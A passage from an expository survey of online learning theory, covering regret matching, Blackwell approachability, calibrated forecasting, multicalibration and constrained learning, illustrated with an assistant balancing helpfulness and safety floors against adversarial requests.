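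Regret matching became a standard component of programs that solve large games such as poker, usually as a variant called regret matching+, which resets negative regrets to zero. If the assistant's eleventh request is hostile, its regrets become 3.5 and −0.5, and both versions then use strict mode for certain. If the twelfth is benign, regret matching lowers the strict probability to 0.875, while regret matching+ lowers it to 0.78 because it has reset the −0.5 to zero. The variant began as a heuristic, but Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, showed that both versions follow from the reduction of Abernethy and colleagues. Choosing the weights with follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard no-regret algorithm, produces regret matching, and choosing them with online mirror descent, another such algorithm, produces regret matching+.

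This connection also let them add predictions of the next payoff. Accurate predictions reduce the constant in the bound on the distance. They tested a predictive version of regret matching+ on 18 benchmark games, using the previous round's losses as the prediction. In Battleship and a pursuit game, it was between a thousand and a million times more accurate than earlier methods after 500 iterations. In two of the three poker games, an older method was the fastest.

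### What the translation loses

The two problems are equivalent because a solution to either one gives a solution to the other, but that solution may not be the fastest available. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reduction turns a trivial problem into a hard one. The learner must avoid regret towards each of several ordinary actions, but it also has a spare action that adds nothing to any of these regrets. It can stay in the target from the first round by always playing the spare action.

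The reduction uses a no-regret algorithm to choose the weights, and that algorithm's guarantee has to cover every possible sequence of payoffs. Some of these sequences arise only if the learner spreads its play evenly over the ordinary actions, which it has no reason to do. With $k$ ordinary actions, the worst of these sequences cause regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$, so the bound on the distance is of order $\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ even though the best achievable distance is zero. Dann and colleagues also construct a version without a perfect spare action in which the gap can still be arbitrarily large. The bound remains valid, but a developer who uses it to plan a trial may greatly overestimate how many rounds the agent needs.

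Dann and colleagues show that every approachability problem corresponds to a regret problem with exactly the same best rate, provided regret is defined more generally. Their version, improper $\phi$-regret, compares the learner with rules that transform whatever it played, as swap regret does, rather than with one fixed action. It also allows rules that turn an available action into an unavailable one, as long as every rule leaves at least one available action unchanged. Dann and colleagues also prove that some of these problems cannot be converted into the more familiar kinds of regret problem by a linear change of variables. Approachability may therefore describe some problems that the usual language of regret cannot easily express.

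### Gradient equilibrium

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced gradient equilibrium in 2025. Unlike regret, it is an absolute objective. The gradient of a loss gives the direction and steepness of its fastest increase. A sequence of decisions is in gradient equilibrium if the average of the gradients at those decisions tends to zero, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out over time.

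For example, suppose a developer wants to refer 10 per cent of conversations to a person. Each conversation has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system refers those above a threshold. It raises the threshold by 0.09 after each referral and lowers it by 0.01 after each conversation it does not refer. This is gradient descent on the pinball loss, a standard loss for estimating percentiles. If the threshold starts at 0, it stays between −0.01 and 1.09. Its net movement is 0.1 times the difference between the number of referrals and 10 per cent of the conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the referral rate is therefore within about 0.11 percentage points of 10 per cent, whatever the scores were. This does not guarantee that the system referred the right conversations.

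Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that neither low regret nor gradient equilibrium implies the other. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues proved that algorithms for the two goals are nevertheless equally powerful, because gradient equilibrium is equivalent to approachability. A gradient equilibrium problem becomes an approachability problem when the payoff vector is the negative gradient and the target is the single point zero. Conversely, a learner can solve an approachability problem by using a gradient equilibrium algorithm to choose the weights and answering with safe actions as before. Both translations preserve the error rate up to a constant factor.

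The equivalence needs a condition called restorativity, which means that once a decision is far enough from zero, a step against the gradient must not push it further out. The referral threshold satisfies this, since a threshold above 1 can only fall and one below 0 can only rise. A loss with the same slope everywhere does not, even though it is convex and so suitable for regret minimisation. The equivalence is useful in practice because gradient descent with a constant step size is enough for gradient equilibrium. Converting this method through approachability gives regret algorithms that need no tuning of the step size and no advance knowledge of the number of rounds.

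### How the guarantee scales with the number of requirements

A developer may have many more than two requirements, for example a separate floor for each language, topic and type of user. Let $d$ be the number of floors, and suppose every measurement is between −1 and 1. A payoff vector can then be as long as $\sqrt d$, so the earlier bound of $2L/\sqrt T$ for Blackwell's algorithm becomes $2\sqrt{d/T}$. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given distance therefore grows in proportion to $d$.

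Part of the effect of adding requirements comes from how Euclidean distance combines shortfalls. If every average is 0.1 below its floor, the distance is 0.32 with 10 requirements and 3.2 with 1,000. With 1,000 equal shortfalls, the learner would have to reduce each one to about 0.003 to bring the distance down to 0.1. A developer who only needs every average to be within 0.1 of its floor should measure the largest single shortfall instead.

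Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2021), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, give an algorithm for this measure. If the response condition holds, it keeps the expected value of the largest average shortfall to at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{T}}.$$

The numbers of rounds that guarantee a largest shortfall of at most 0.1 under the two bounds are approximately:

| Requirements | Euclidean bound | Exponential weights |
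|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000,000 | 22,100 |

Going from 10 requirements to 1,000 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 3.

The algorithm gives each requirement a weight proportional to $e^{\eta R_j}$, where $R_j$ is its total shortfall so far and $\eta$ is a small constant. It then plays the mixed action with the best worst-case weighted score. For the 1,000 requirements in the table, $\eta$ is 0.0125. Suppose one requirement has a total shortfall of 1,000 points and the other 999 each have a total shortfall of 100. Exponential weights give the worst requirement about 99 per cent of the weight, while the projection algorithm, whose weights are proportional to the shortfalls, gives it about 1 per cent.

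The logarithm comes from the quantity that the proof tracks, the sum $\Phi=\sum_j e^{\eta R_j}$. Every shortfall starts at zero, so $\Phi$ starts at $d$. Because the learner's action is safe for the current weights, each round multiplies $\Phi$ by at most $1+4\eta^2$ in expectation. The largest shortfall cannot exceed $\ln\Phi/\eta$, so after $T$ rounds its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_j R_j\Big]\le\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+4\eta T.$$

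The best choice of $\eta$ makes the right-hand side $4\sqrt{T\ln d}$, and dividing by $T$ gives the bound on the average.

The same method works for requirements on weighted sums of measurements. Lee, Noarov and colleagues show that if the target is the overlap of $n$ halfspaces, and the payoffs and halfspaces are scaled to a standard size, $64\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring the expected worst violation down to $\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the number of measurements. They note that the result is equivalent to one Perchet published in 2015.

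When the payoff vector consists of regrets, their algorithm becomes classical exponential weights, which chooses actions with probabilities that fall exponentially with their past losses. Regret matching and exponential weights thus solve the same approachability problem with different measures of distance. Dann and colleagues note that with $K$ actions, the Euclidean version guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$, while the best possible order is $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For 1,000 actions, the first is about 12 times the second. These are worst-case guarantees, however, and Farina and colleagues report that in practice regret matching+ has outperformed methods with better guarantees.

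The logarithm applies only to the number of rounds. The developer still has to measure all $d$ quantities in every round, and the learner has to solve an optimisation problem that includes all of them. Progress towards meeting a floor for a rare type of user is also slow, since most rounds provide no evidence about that type.

### Targets that are approachable only separately

Adding a requirement can also make the whole target unapproachable, so that no number of rounds is enough. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A learner divides its probability between two actions. One requirement is that the average probability of the first action be zero, and the other is that the average probability of the second action be zero. The learner can meet either requirement alone by always playing the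 other action, but it can't meet both because the two averages always add up to 1.

The assistant has the same problem when the developer raises both floors by 0.2. Each floor is approachable separately, because open mode meets the new helpfulness floor on all traffic and strict mode meets the new safety floor on all traffic. But the two floors are not approachable together, as the case with 40 per cent hostile traffic showed.

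Hu and colleagues identify an extra condition that makes several targets approachable together. For any choice of halfspace around each target, and any weights on the targets that add up to 1, a single mixed action must satisfy the weighted average of the halfspace conditions against every adversary. This is essentially Blackwell's halfspace condition for the combined target. The raised floors fail it when helpfulness has a weight of 4/7 and safety 3/7, because every mixed action then has an average score of −0.13 if 40 per cent of the traffic is hostile.

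If the condition holds, a developer can combine separate algorithms for the separate targets. Each algorithm chooses weights within its own target, exponential weights set how much each target counts, and the learner plays the mixed action that the condition guarantees. For $m$ targets, the error on each is at most its own algorithm's regret per round plus $L\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$, where $L$ now bounds the size of any single weighted payoff. With $L=1$, the second term falls to 0.1 after about 460 rounds for 10 targets and about 1,400 for 1,000. Hu and colleagues prove that the condition always holds for a broad class of prediction problems in which every payoff is proportional to the gap between forecast and outcome. In other problems, the developer has to check the condition for all the targets together, because targets that each pass a separate test can still conflict.

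## Calibrated forecasts as a second route to meeting constraints

Blackwell's response condition concerns a learner who knows the mix of conditions before choosing. Unlike the projection algorithm, a second method forecasts this mix in every round and responds as if the forecast were correct. The forecasts can be wrong in individual rounds but have to be calibrated, meaning that across the rounds with the same forecast, outcomes occur at the forecast frequencies.

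### Scoring a forecast record

Suppose the assistant with two modes forecasts the probability that each request will be hostile. After 20 requests, its record is:

| Forecast | Requests | Hostile requests expected | Hostile requests observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The calibration error is the sum of the gaps, here 3.2, or 0.16 per request. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, write it as

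$$\text{calerr}(T)=\sum_{p}\big|m_T(p)-p\,n_T(p)\big|,$$

where $n_T(p)$ is the number of rounds with forecast $p$ and $m_T(p)$ is the number of those rounds in which the event occurred. A forecaster is calibrated if its error per round tends to zero.

Calibration is a modest requirement. If hostile and benign requests alternate, a forecaster that always gives a 50 per cent chance of a hostile request is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't help distinguish the two. Such forecasts can still be good enough to keep long-run averages above required minimums.

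### Why the forecaster has to randomise

An adversary that knows the forecasting method and the history can defeat any forecaster that does not randomise, because it can work out the next forecast. If the forecast is 50 per cent or less, it sends a hostile request, and otherwise it sends a benign one. Every request with a forecast of 40 per cent is then hostile, and every request with a forecast of 60 per cent is benign. Errors among requests with the same forecast all have the same sign, so they never cancel, and the average error per round stays at 0.5 or more. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) credits Oakes and Dawid with the result that calibration requires randomisation.

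A forecaster that draws its forecast at random avoids this problem, because the adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated against every adversary.

Foster showed a year later that their result follows from Blackwell's theorem. Mannor and Stoltz, and independently Abernethy and colleagues, found a shorter version of this proof, which uses the response condition. The forecaster chooses from a grid of probabilities with spacing $\varepsilon$, for example 0, 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. The payoff vector has one entry for each grid point. If the forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $y$ (1 for hostile, 0 for benign), the entry for $p$ is $y-p$ and the others are zero. In the record above, the average payoff vector has entries of 0.1, 0 and −0.06 for the three forecasts used. Their absolute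 values add up to 0.16, the calibration error per request.

The target is the closed, convex set of vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most $\varepsilon/2$. It is a small region around zero, rather than the zero vector alone, because forecasts restricted to a grid cannot always reach zero exactly. For example, if each request is hostile with probability 0.43, forecasts in tenths must be wrong by at least three percentage points.

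To check the response condition, suppose the forecaster knows that the next request is hostile with probability $q$ and announces the nearest grid point $p$. The only non-zero entry of the expected payoff vector is then $q-p$, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ in absolute value, so the vector is in the target. By Blackwell's theorem, the target is approachable.

The mixed action in this game is a probability distribution over forecasts. Mannor and Stoltz point out that the forecaster cannot announce the distribution's mean rather than a forecast drawn at random from it. The mean belongs to a different entry of the payoff vector, and announcing it would make the method deterministic again.

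Abernethy and colleagues turn the proof into a fast algorithm. A no-regret algorithm gives each grid point a weight between −1 and 1. The weight tends to be positive where hostile requests have been more frequent than forecast and negative where they have been less frequent. If the weight at 0 per cent is not positive, the forecaster announces 0, and if the weight at 100 per cent is not negative, it announces 100. Otherwise the weights must change sign between two neighbouring grid points, and the forecaster picks one of those two at random.

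For example, suppose the weight is 0.6 at 40 per cent and −0.2 at 50 per cent. The forecaster announces 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4. The expected weighted payoff is

$$0.6\cdot\tfrac14\,(y-0.4)-0.2\cdot\tfrac34\,(y-0.5)=0.015.$$

The outcome $y$ cancels, so the result is the same whichever kind of request the adversary sends. It never exceeds half the grid spacing, as the halfspace condition requires. Binary search finds the right pair of neighbours, so the computing time per round grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A forecaster can become fully calibrated by switching to finer grids over time.

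### From forecasts to constraints

Perchet (2010), in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*, uses calibrated forecasts to approach any convex target that satisfies the response condition. The argument has four steps:

1. For each forecast $p$ on the grid, the learner fixes a mixed action $x(p)$ that would be acceptable if $p$ were the true mix, so that $r(x(p),p)$ is in the target set $S$.
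2. In each round, it draws its action from $x(p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the current forecast.
3. In all the rounds with the same forecast $p$, the learner has used the same mixed action. Calibration ensures that the actual mix in those rounds was close to $p$, unless the group is too small to matter. Since expected payoffs depend linearly on the mix, the group's average payoff is close to $r(x(p),p)$.
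4. The overall average is a weighted average of the group averages. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so the overall average is close to $S$.

The target's convexity matters only in step 4. In Blackwell's example of a target with two pieces, one group of rounds might have a first average of 1 and another a first average of one half. Both groups' averages can be in the target, but if the groups are equally large, the overall first average is three quarters, which lies in the gap between the pieces.

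The assistant can use a simple rule for its reply, choosing strict mode with probability 0.4 plus half the forecast. If a forecast $p$ is right, average helpfulness is $p^2-0.7p+0.2$ and average safety is $2p^2-1.9p+0.5$, measured from their floors. Both are positive for every $p$. For the 20 requests above, the expected averages are:

| Forecast | Strict probability | Helpfulness and safety if the forecast is right | Helpfulness and safety at the observed frequency |
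|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | (0.10, 0.20) | (0.20, −0.10) |
| 50% | 0.65 | (0.10, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.05) |
| 80% | 0.80 | (0.28, 0.26) | (−0.05, 0.35) |

The assistant missed its safety floor in the rounds with forecasts of 20 per cent, which were too low, and its helpfulness floor in the rounds with forecasts of 80 per cent, which were too high. Over all 20 requests it cleared both floors, with averages of 0.12 for safety and 0.035 for helpfulness, because surpluses in other rounds offset the shortfalls. In general, a calibration error of $e$ per round lowers expected average safety by at most $1.9e$ and expected average helpfulness by at most $1.3e$. The rule's built-in surplus is large enough that both floors hold in expectation when the error is below 0.025 per round.

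Both this method and the projection algorithm require the assistant to know the payoff table beforehand. To keep its forecasts calibrated, the assistant must also learn after each round whether the request was hostile, while the projection algorithm needs only the two scores. But calibrated forecasts make the floors hold within every large group of rounds that received the same forecast, as well as overall.

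Perchet also shows that the connection is circular, since a learner can obtain regret minimisation from approachability and calibration from a form of regret minimisation. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, explains how Foster and Vohra obtained calibration using swap regret, which measures how much better a learner would have done by replacing every use of each action with a fixed alternative. They treated each forecast as an action and scored it by its squared error. In the record above, replacing every forecast of 20 per cent with 40 per cent would have lowered the average squared error in those rounds by $0.2^2=0.04$. Every gap in calibration creates swap regret in this way, so a forecaster with no swap regret is calibrated.

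### How many rounds calibration takes

Foster and Vohra's result gave a calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$. This rate also follows from an argument by Sergiu Hart, which *Calibeating* (2022) describes as the simplest proof that calibrated forecasts exist. Suppose the adversary must reveal its strategy first, so the forecaster knows the probability of each outcome. The forecaster rounds this probability to one of $m$ values, which adds at most about $T/m$ to the total error. Chance adds a second error, because the number of hostile requests in a group of $k$ rounds typically differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt k$. Over $m$ equal groups, these differences add up to about $\sqrt{mT}$. The two errors balance when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do as well without seeing the adversary's strategy, although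 the proof does not provide a procedure.

For over two decades nobody knew whether a forecaster could beat this rate. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can, by making deliberately inaccurate forecasts that offset earlier errors. Suppose requests with a forecast of 40 per cent have been hostile too often, and the forecaster knows that the next request is hostile with probability 0.3. If it announces 40 per cent anyway, it reduces the excess of hostile requests at that forecast by 0.1 in expectation. The paper analyses how many errors can be cancelled this way by using a board game in which one player places plus and minus signs and tries to remove as many as possible.

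Their improvement was by an unspecified, very small amount. Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for the board game and obtained the first explicit exponent below two thirds. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives a forecaster that beats the old rate in a practical amount of computing time, and reports that the best upper and lower bounds still do not meet. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds compare as follows:

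| Bound | Growth of total error | Total for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classical upper bound | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Best upper bound | $T^{0.662942288}$ | 9,500 |
| Best lower bound | $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,830 |
| Projection algorithm, for comparison | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

Full calibration is therefore a slower way to meet floors, at least in the worst case. If the error per round were exactly $T^{-1/3}$, the assistant would need 64,000 rounds to reduce it to 0.025. The projection algorithm's bound guaranteed that the expected averages would meet both floors after about 3,300 rounds.

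Calibration becomes much harder as the number of possible outcomes grows. If the developer distinguishes ten types of request instead of two, each forecast is a list of ten probabilities. If each probability is a multiple of a tenth, there are 92,378 such lists, compared with 11 for two types. With $d$ outcomes, classical algorithms take on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d}$ rounds to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ per round.

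Peng found an algorithm that needs about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ rounds, which is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$. In each round, it picks at random from a set of simple forecasters, each of which reports the outcome frequencies over a recent window of a different length. If frequencies keep changing from one short window to the next, the outcomes within each short window are more predictable than those in the long one. Predictability cannot keep increasing indefinitely as the windows shrink, so the average error over all the window lengths is small.

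The new bound is better than the classical one only when there are many outcomes and the accuracy is coarse. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is better when there are more than about 240 outcomes. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are enough outcomes, any algorithm for full calibration needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially in some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

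### Accuracy where decisions need it

Most agents do not need full calibration. Under the assistant's reply rule, total expected safety differs from what the forecasts implied by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1.9)(y_t-p_t),$$

and total expected helpfulness differs by the same sum with $0.3+p_t$ in place of $2p_t-1.9$. Both differences are small if $\sum_t (y_t-p_t)$ and $\sum_t p_t(y_t-p_t)$ are small. The assistant therefore needs forecasts that pass two tests, however fine the grid is.

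Smooth calibration covers all such gradual rules because it requires $\sum_t f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ to be small for every function $f$ that changes slowly with the forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best possible error is of order $\sqrt T$, the same order as for the projection algorithm. Smooth calibration gives no such guarantee for an agent that changes its action abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold.

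Georgy Noarov and colleagues deal with abrupt choices in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) describes their method as one in which the designer lists the events that matter and the forecaster keeps its predictions unbiased over the rounds in which each event occurs. A typical event is that an agent who trusts the prediction takes a particular action. An agent with five actions creates five such events, even if each prediction is a list of 100 numbers. The total error on an event grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds in which it occurs, and only logarithmically with the number of events.

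Some applications need more than ordinary calibration. Suppose a set of requests, half of them in English, each get a 30 per cent forecast of being hostile. If 10 per cent of the English requests and 50 per cent of the others are hostile, the forecasts are calibrated overall, but an assistant that relies on them could miss a floor in each language group. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a given list.

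*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration is strictly harder than ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups that depend only on the request, a forecaster can run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, and the rate stays the same. But if groups may also depend on the forecast, three are enough to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$. They contain, respectively, the rounds in which the forecast is well above the true probability, well below it, and close to it. A forecaster that shifts its forecasts to offset old errors builds up bias in one of the first two groups, and one that forecasts the true probability builds up random error in the third. Known algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors, and their error with a million groups is only about 1.4 times their error with a thousand.

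In omniprediction, many users rely on the same forecasts. Each user has a loss function and acts as if the forecasts were true. The forecasts must let every user do almost as well, measured by that user's loss, as the best rule in some comparison class. This lets a developer train a predictor before knowing the users' loss functions. Hu and colleagues achieve omniprediction by combining calibration with a further accuracy requirement for the comparison class. For $k$ outcomes and an error of $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-(k+1)}$ rounds, which is $10^{11}$ for ten outcomes and an error of 0.1. They explain that any method combining these two requirements needs a number of rounds exponential in $k$.

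### One forecast for many constrained agents

In *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025), Bechavod and colleagues extended omniprediction to agents that must also meet constraints over time. They improved the method a month later.

In each round $t$, a forecaster publishes a prediction $p_t$ of an outcome $y_t$, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each agent has a finite set of actions, a utility function $u(a,y)$ to maximise, and constraint functions $c_j(a,y)$, which are positive when the agent breaches constraint $j$. Both $u$ and $c_j$ must be linear in $y$. The agent discards every action that would breach a constraint if the prediction were true, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted utility. It doesn't need to remember earlier rounds.

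The method controls signed violation, the sum of $c_j(a_t,y_t)$ over all rounds, so slack in some rounds can offset breaches in others. It also controls regret on utility against the best fixed action that satisfies every constraint in every round. This benchmark is restrictive, but Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu had proved in 2009 that no learner can always compete with the best action that satisfies the constraints only on average. The main results also assume strict feasibility, which means that some benchmark action keeps every $c_j$ at or below $-\lambda$ in every round, for a margin $\lambda>0$.

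The forecaster uses the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues to keep its predictions unbiased on two kinds of event: a given agent takes a given action, or the prediction rules out a given action under a given constraint. The bound on signed violation then follows in three steps:

1. Whenever the prediction leaves at least one action available, the agent takes an action with no predicted breach.
2. Over all the rounds in which the agent takes a particular action, the predictions are nearly unbiased. Since the constraints are linear, the actual violation in those rounds is close to the predicted one. Over all actions, the difference is of order $\sqrt T$.
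3. If the prediction leaves no action available, it has wrongly ruled out the benchmark action and overestimated one of its constraint values by more than $\lambda$. In $n$ such rounds for one constraint, the overestimates add up to more than $\lambda n$. But the predictions are nearly unbiased on this event too, so the total can be at most about $\sqrt n+T^{1/4}$. It follows that $n$ is at most of order $1/\lambda^2+T^{1/4}/\lambda$.

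With a margin of $T^{-1/4}$ (about 0.03 for a million rounds), step 3 allows about $\sqrt T$ bad rounds, so signed violation is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. A similar argument gives the same rate for regret. Bechavod and colleagues mention a margin of about $1/\sqrt T$ in their overview, but their proof does not support the $\sqrt T$ rate at that margin, because $1/\lambda^2$ would be about $T$.

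Another version covers benchmark actions with no margin. The agent accepts actions with a predicted violation of up to $\eta$. This adds at most $\eta T$ to the total violation, but the prediction rules out the benchmark action less often. The two main terms are then $1/\eta^2$ and $\eta T$, which are equal when $\eta=T^{-1/3}$, so both regret and signed violation are of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 0.01 per round, compared with 0.001 for a total of order $\sqrt{T}$.

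The improvement over their first paper is in the guarantees for parts of the sequence. The earlier bounds grew in proportion to the number of subsequences covered, and each agent had to keep a list of actions that had not yet breached a constraint. The new bounds grow only logarithmically in that number, so they can cover all of the roughly $T^2/2$ stretches of consecutive rounds at once. An agent can therefore compete with a benchmark that occasionally changes its action, as long as each action is feasible throughout the stretch in which the benchmark uses it. With $\Delta$ changes and a suitable margin, regret is of order $\sqrt{T\Delta}$.

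The assistant example shows how much the benchmark matters. If benign and hostile requests are interleaved, neither mode is feasible in every round, so the guarantee does not apply, even though Blackwell's theorem shows that both floors are approachable. If traffic arrives in long blocks of one kind, open mode is feasible in the benign blocks and strict mode in the hostile ones, and the bounds hold within each block even if the assistant doesn't know where the block begins. A developer could also add a third action that meets both floors on all traffic, such as referring a request to a person. The guarantee would then cover interleaved traffic too, but it would only require the assistant's utility to match that of referring every request.

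## Seeking reward when the environment controls the constraints

An agent can meet all its constraints and still do little useful work, so a developer usually wants the highest reward that the constraints allow. If a constraint depends only on the agent's own actions, as a spending limit does, the agent can get as much reward in the long run as the best fixed mixed action for the conditions that actually occur. If the constraint also depends on the environment, this may be impossible, as *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved using a game with only two actions and two conditions.

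### A game in which no learner can match hindsight

The learner picks a row and the adversary picks a column. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost, and the learner must keep its long-run average cost at or below 0.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Bottom row | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The top row always gives a reward of 1 but violates a constraint whenever the second column comes up. The bottom row never violates the constraint, but it gives no reward.

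Let $q$ be the share of rounds with the second column and $\alpha$ the share in which the learner uses the top row. If the learner mixes the rows in the same proportion throughout, its averages are

$$\text{reward}=\alpha-(1-\alpha)q,\qquad \text{cost}=2\alpha q-1.$$

A learner that knew $q$ beforehand would use the top row as often as the cost limit allows. That means always if $q$ is at most one half, and a share of $1/(2q)$ otherwise. The best reward in hindsight is therefore

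$$r^*(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2q}-q & \text{if } q\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The adversary can keep the learner below this level by working in cycles. In each cycle, it picks the second column until the learner's share of top rows since the start of the game is at most three quarters, then picks the first column for the same number of rounds. If the share never fell that far, the adversary would stay with the second column and the average cost would end up at one half or more. Every cycle therefore finishes if the learner meets the constraint.

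At the end of a cycle, the two columns have occurred equally often, so the best reward in hindsight is 1. Suppose the cycle ends at round $t$ and the adversary switched columns after round $t'$. The learner had used the top row at most $3t'/4$ times by then. Even if it used the top row in every later round, its total is at most

$$\tfrac34t'+(t-t')=t-\tfrac14t'\le\tfrac78t,$$

because the run of first columns is no longer than everything before it, which makes $t'$ at least $t/2$. The bottom row never earns more than 0, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8. This happens at the end of every cycle, so the learner falls at least 1/8 short of hindsight infinitely often.

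For example, suppose the first cycle has 1,000 rounds of each column, and the learner uses the top row 750 times in the first half and always in the second. It earns 500 in the first half and 1,000 in the second, an average of 0.75 per round. Using the top row in all 2,000 rounds would have earned 1 per round at an average cost of 0. But the learner could not know that the run of second columns would end. If the run had continued, the learner would have needed the bottom row half the time.

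This result is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. The goal can be written as a target set if the payoff vector also records the adversary's column, so that the average payoff vector includes $q$. The target set then contains the vectors with reward at least $r^*(q)$ and cost at most 0. A learner that knows $q$ always has an acceptable reply, so the response condition holds, but the target set is not convex. It contains a point with $q=0$ and reward 1 and a point with $q=1$ and reward 0, but not their midpoint, where $q=1/2$ and the reward of $1/2$ is below $r^*(1/2)$.

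### What a learner can guarantee

The remedy is to make the target convex by lowering the goal from $r^*$ to its convex hull $r^c$, the largest convex function that never exceeds $r^*$. In the game, this is the straight line $r^c(q)=1-q$. The response condition still holds for the lower goal, so the new target is approachable. Mannor and colleagues prove this for any number of constraints, provided a learner who knew the mix of conditions could always meet all the constraints.

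With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more than $r^c$. In the game, the adversary can begin with a run of second columns much longer than everything before it. The learner's average cost must be close to 0 or lower when the run ends, so it can use the top row in at most about half of these rounds. Its average reward over the run is then at most about 0. An equally long run of first columns gives a reward of at most 1 per round, so the overall average is at most about one half, which is the value of $1-q$. Mannor and colleagues left open whether the convex hull is also the best possible guarantee with several constraints.

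Their existence proof does not give a practical method, because finding the nearest point of the target may be hard. They therefore also give a strategy that uses calibrated forecasts of the adversary's column. In each round, the learner plays the mixed action with the highest reward among those that would meet the constraint if the forecast were correct. Over the rounds with forecast $q_i$, its average reward is close to $r^*(q_i)$ and its average cost is at most slightly above 0. If $w_i$ is the share of rounds with that forecast, the overall reward is close to

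$$\sum_i w_i\,r^*(q_i)\;\ge\;r^c\Big(\sum_i w_iq_i\Big),$$

and calibration makes the average forecast on the right close to the true $q$.

More informative forecasts can lower this strategy's reward. Suppose the two columns alternate. A forecaster that always gives the second column a 50 per cent chance is calibrated, and a learner that follows it always uses the top row, with an average reward of 1 and an average cost of 0. A forecaster that predicts every column correctly is also calibrated, but a learner that follows it uses the top row against the first column and an even mixture against the second, with an average reward of one half and an average cost of −0.5. The strategy meets the constraint separately for each forecast, so the learner can't use the slack from the first column to play the top row more often against the second.

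Convergence may also be slow. Mannor and colleagues cite a general result that the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$, while no method can shrink it faster than $t^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, these rates give gaps of 0.01 and 0.001 after a million rounds. They warn that the calibrated strategy could be even slower.

One test of related methods used a processor that saves power by sleeping. Windows sends the processor a signal every 16 milliseconds, and the controller then decides when to put it to sleep before the next signal. The reward is the share of the interval that the processor sleeps before anything wakes it. The cost is 1 if an interrupt arrives during sleep, because waking up causes a delay for the user, and 0 otherwise. If the controller puts the processor to sleep after 8 milliseconds and no interrupt arrives, the reward is 0.5 and the cost is 0. If an interrupt arrives at 12.8 milliseconds,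 the reward is 0.3 and the cost is 1.

The data came from a 90-minute benchmark that simulates an average Windows user and includes more than 500,000 interrupts. Mannor and colleagues compared two methods, including in a test that limited the average cost to 0.3. One method used exponential weights on the actions. It doubled the weight on cost whenever the average cost was above the limit and halved it otherwise. The other method forecast the next interrupt, giving more weight to recent ones, and chose the best action that would meet the limit under that forecast. If the average cost was already too high, it chose the action with the lowest expected cost. For the same average cost, the forecasting method saved more power. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the forecasts are guaranteed to be calibrated only with two possible conditions, and this problem had ten.

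### Easier benchmarks

Most later researchers use the same benchmark as the omniprediction results, a fixed action that meets the constraint in every round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) describes this weaker benchmark as a response to the 2009 impossibility result.

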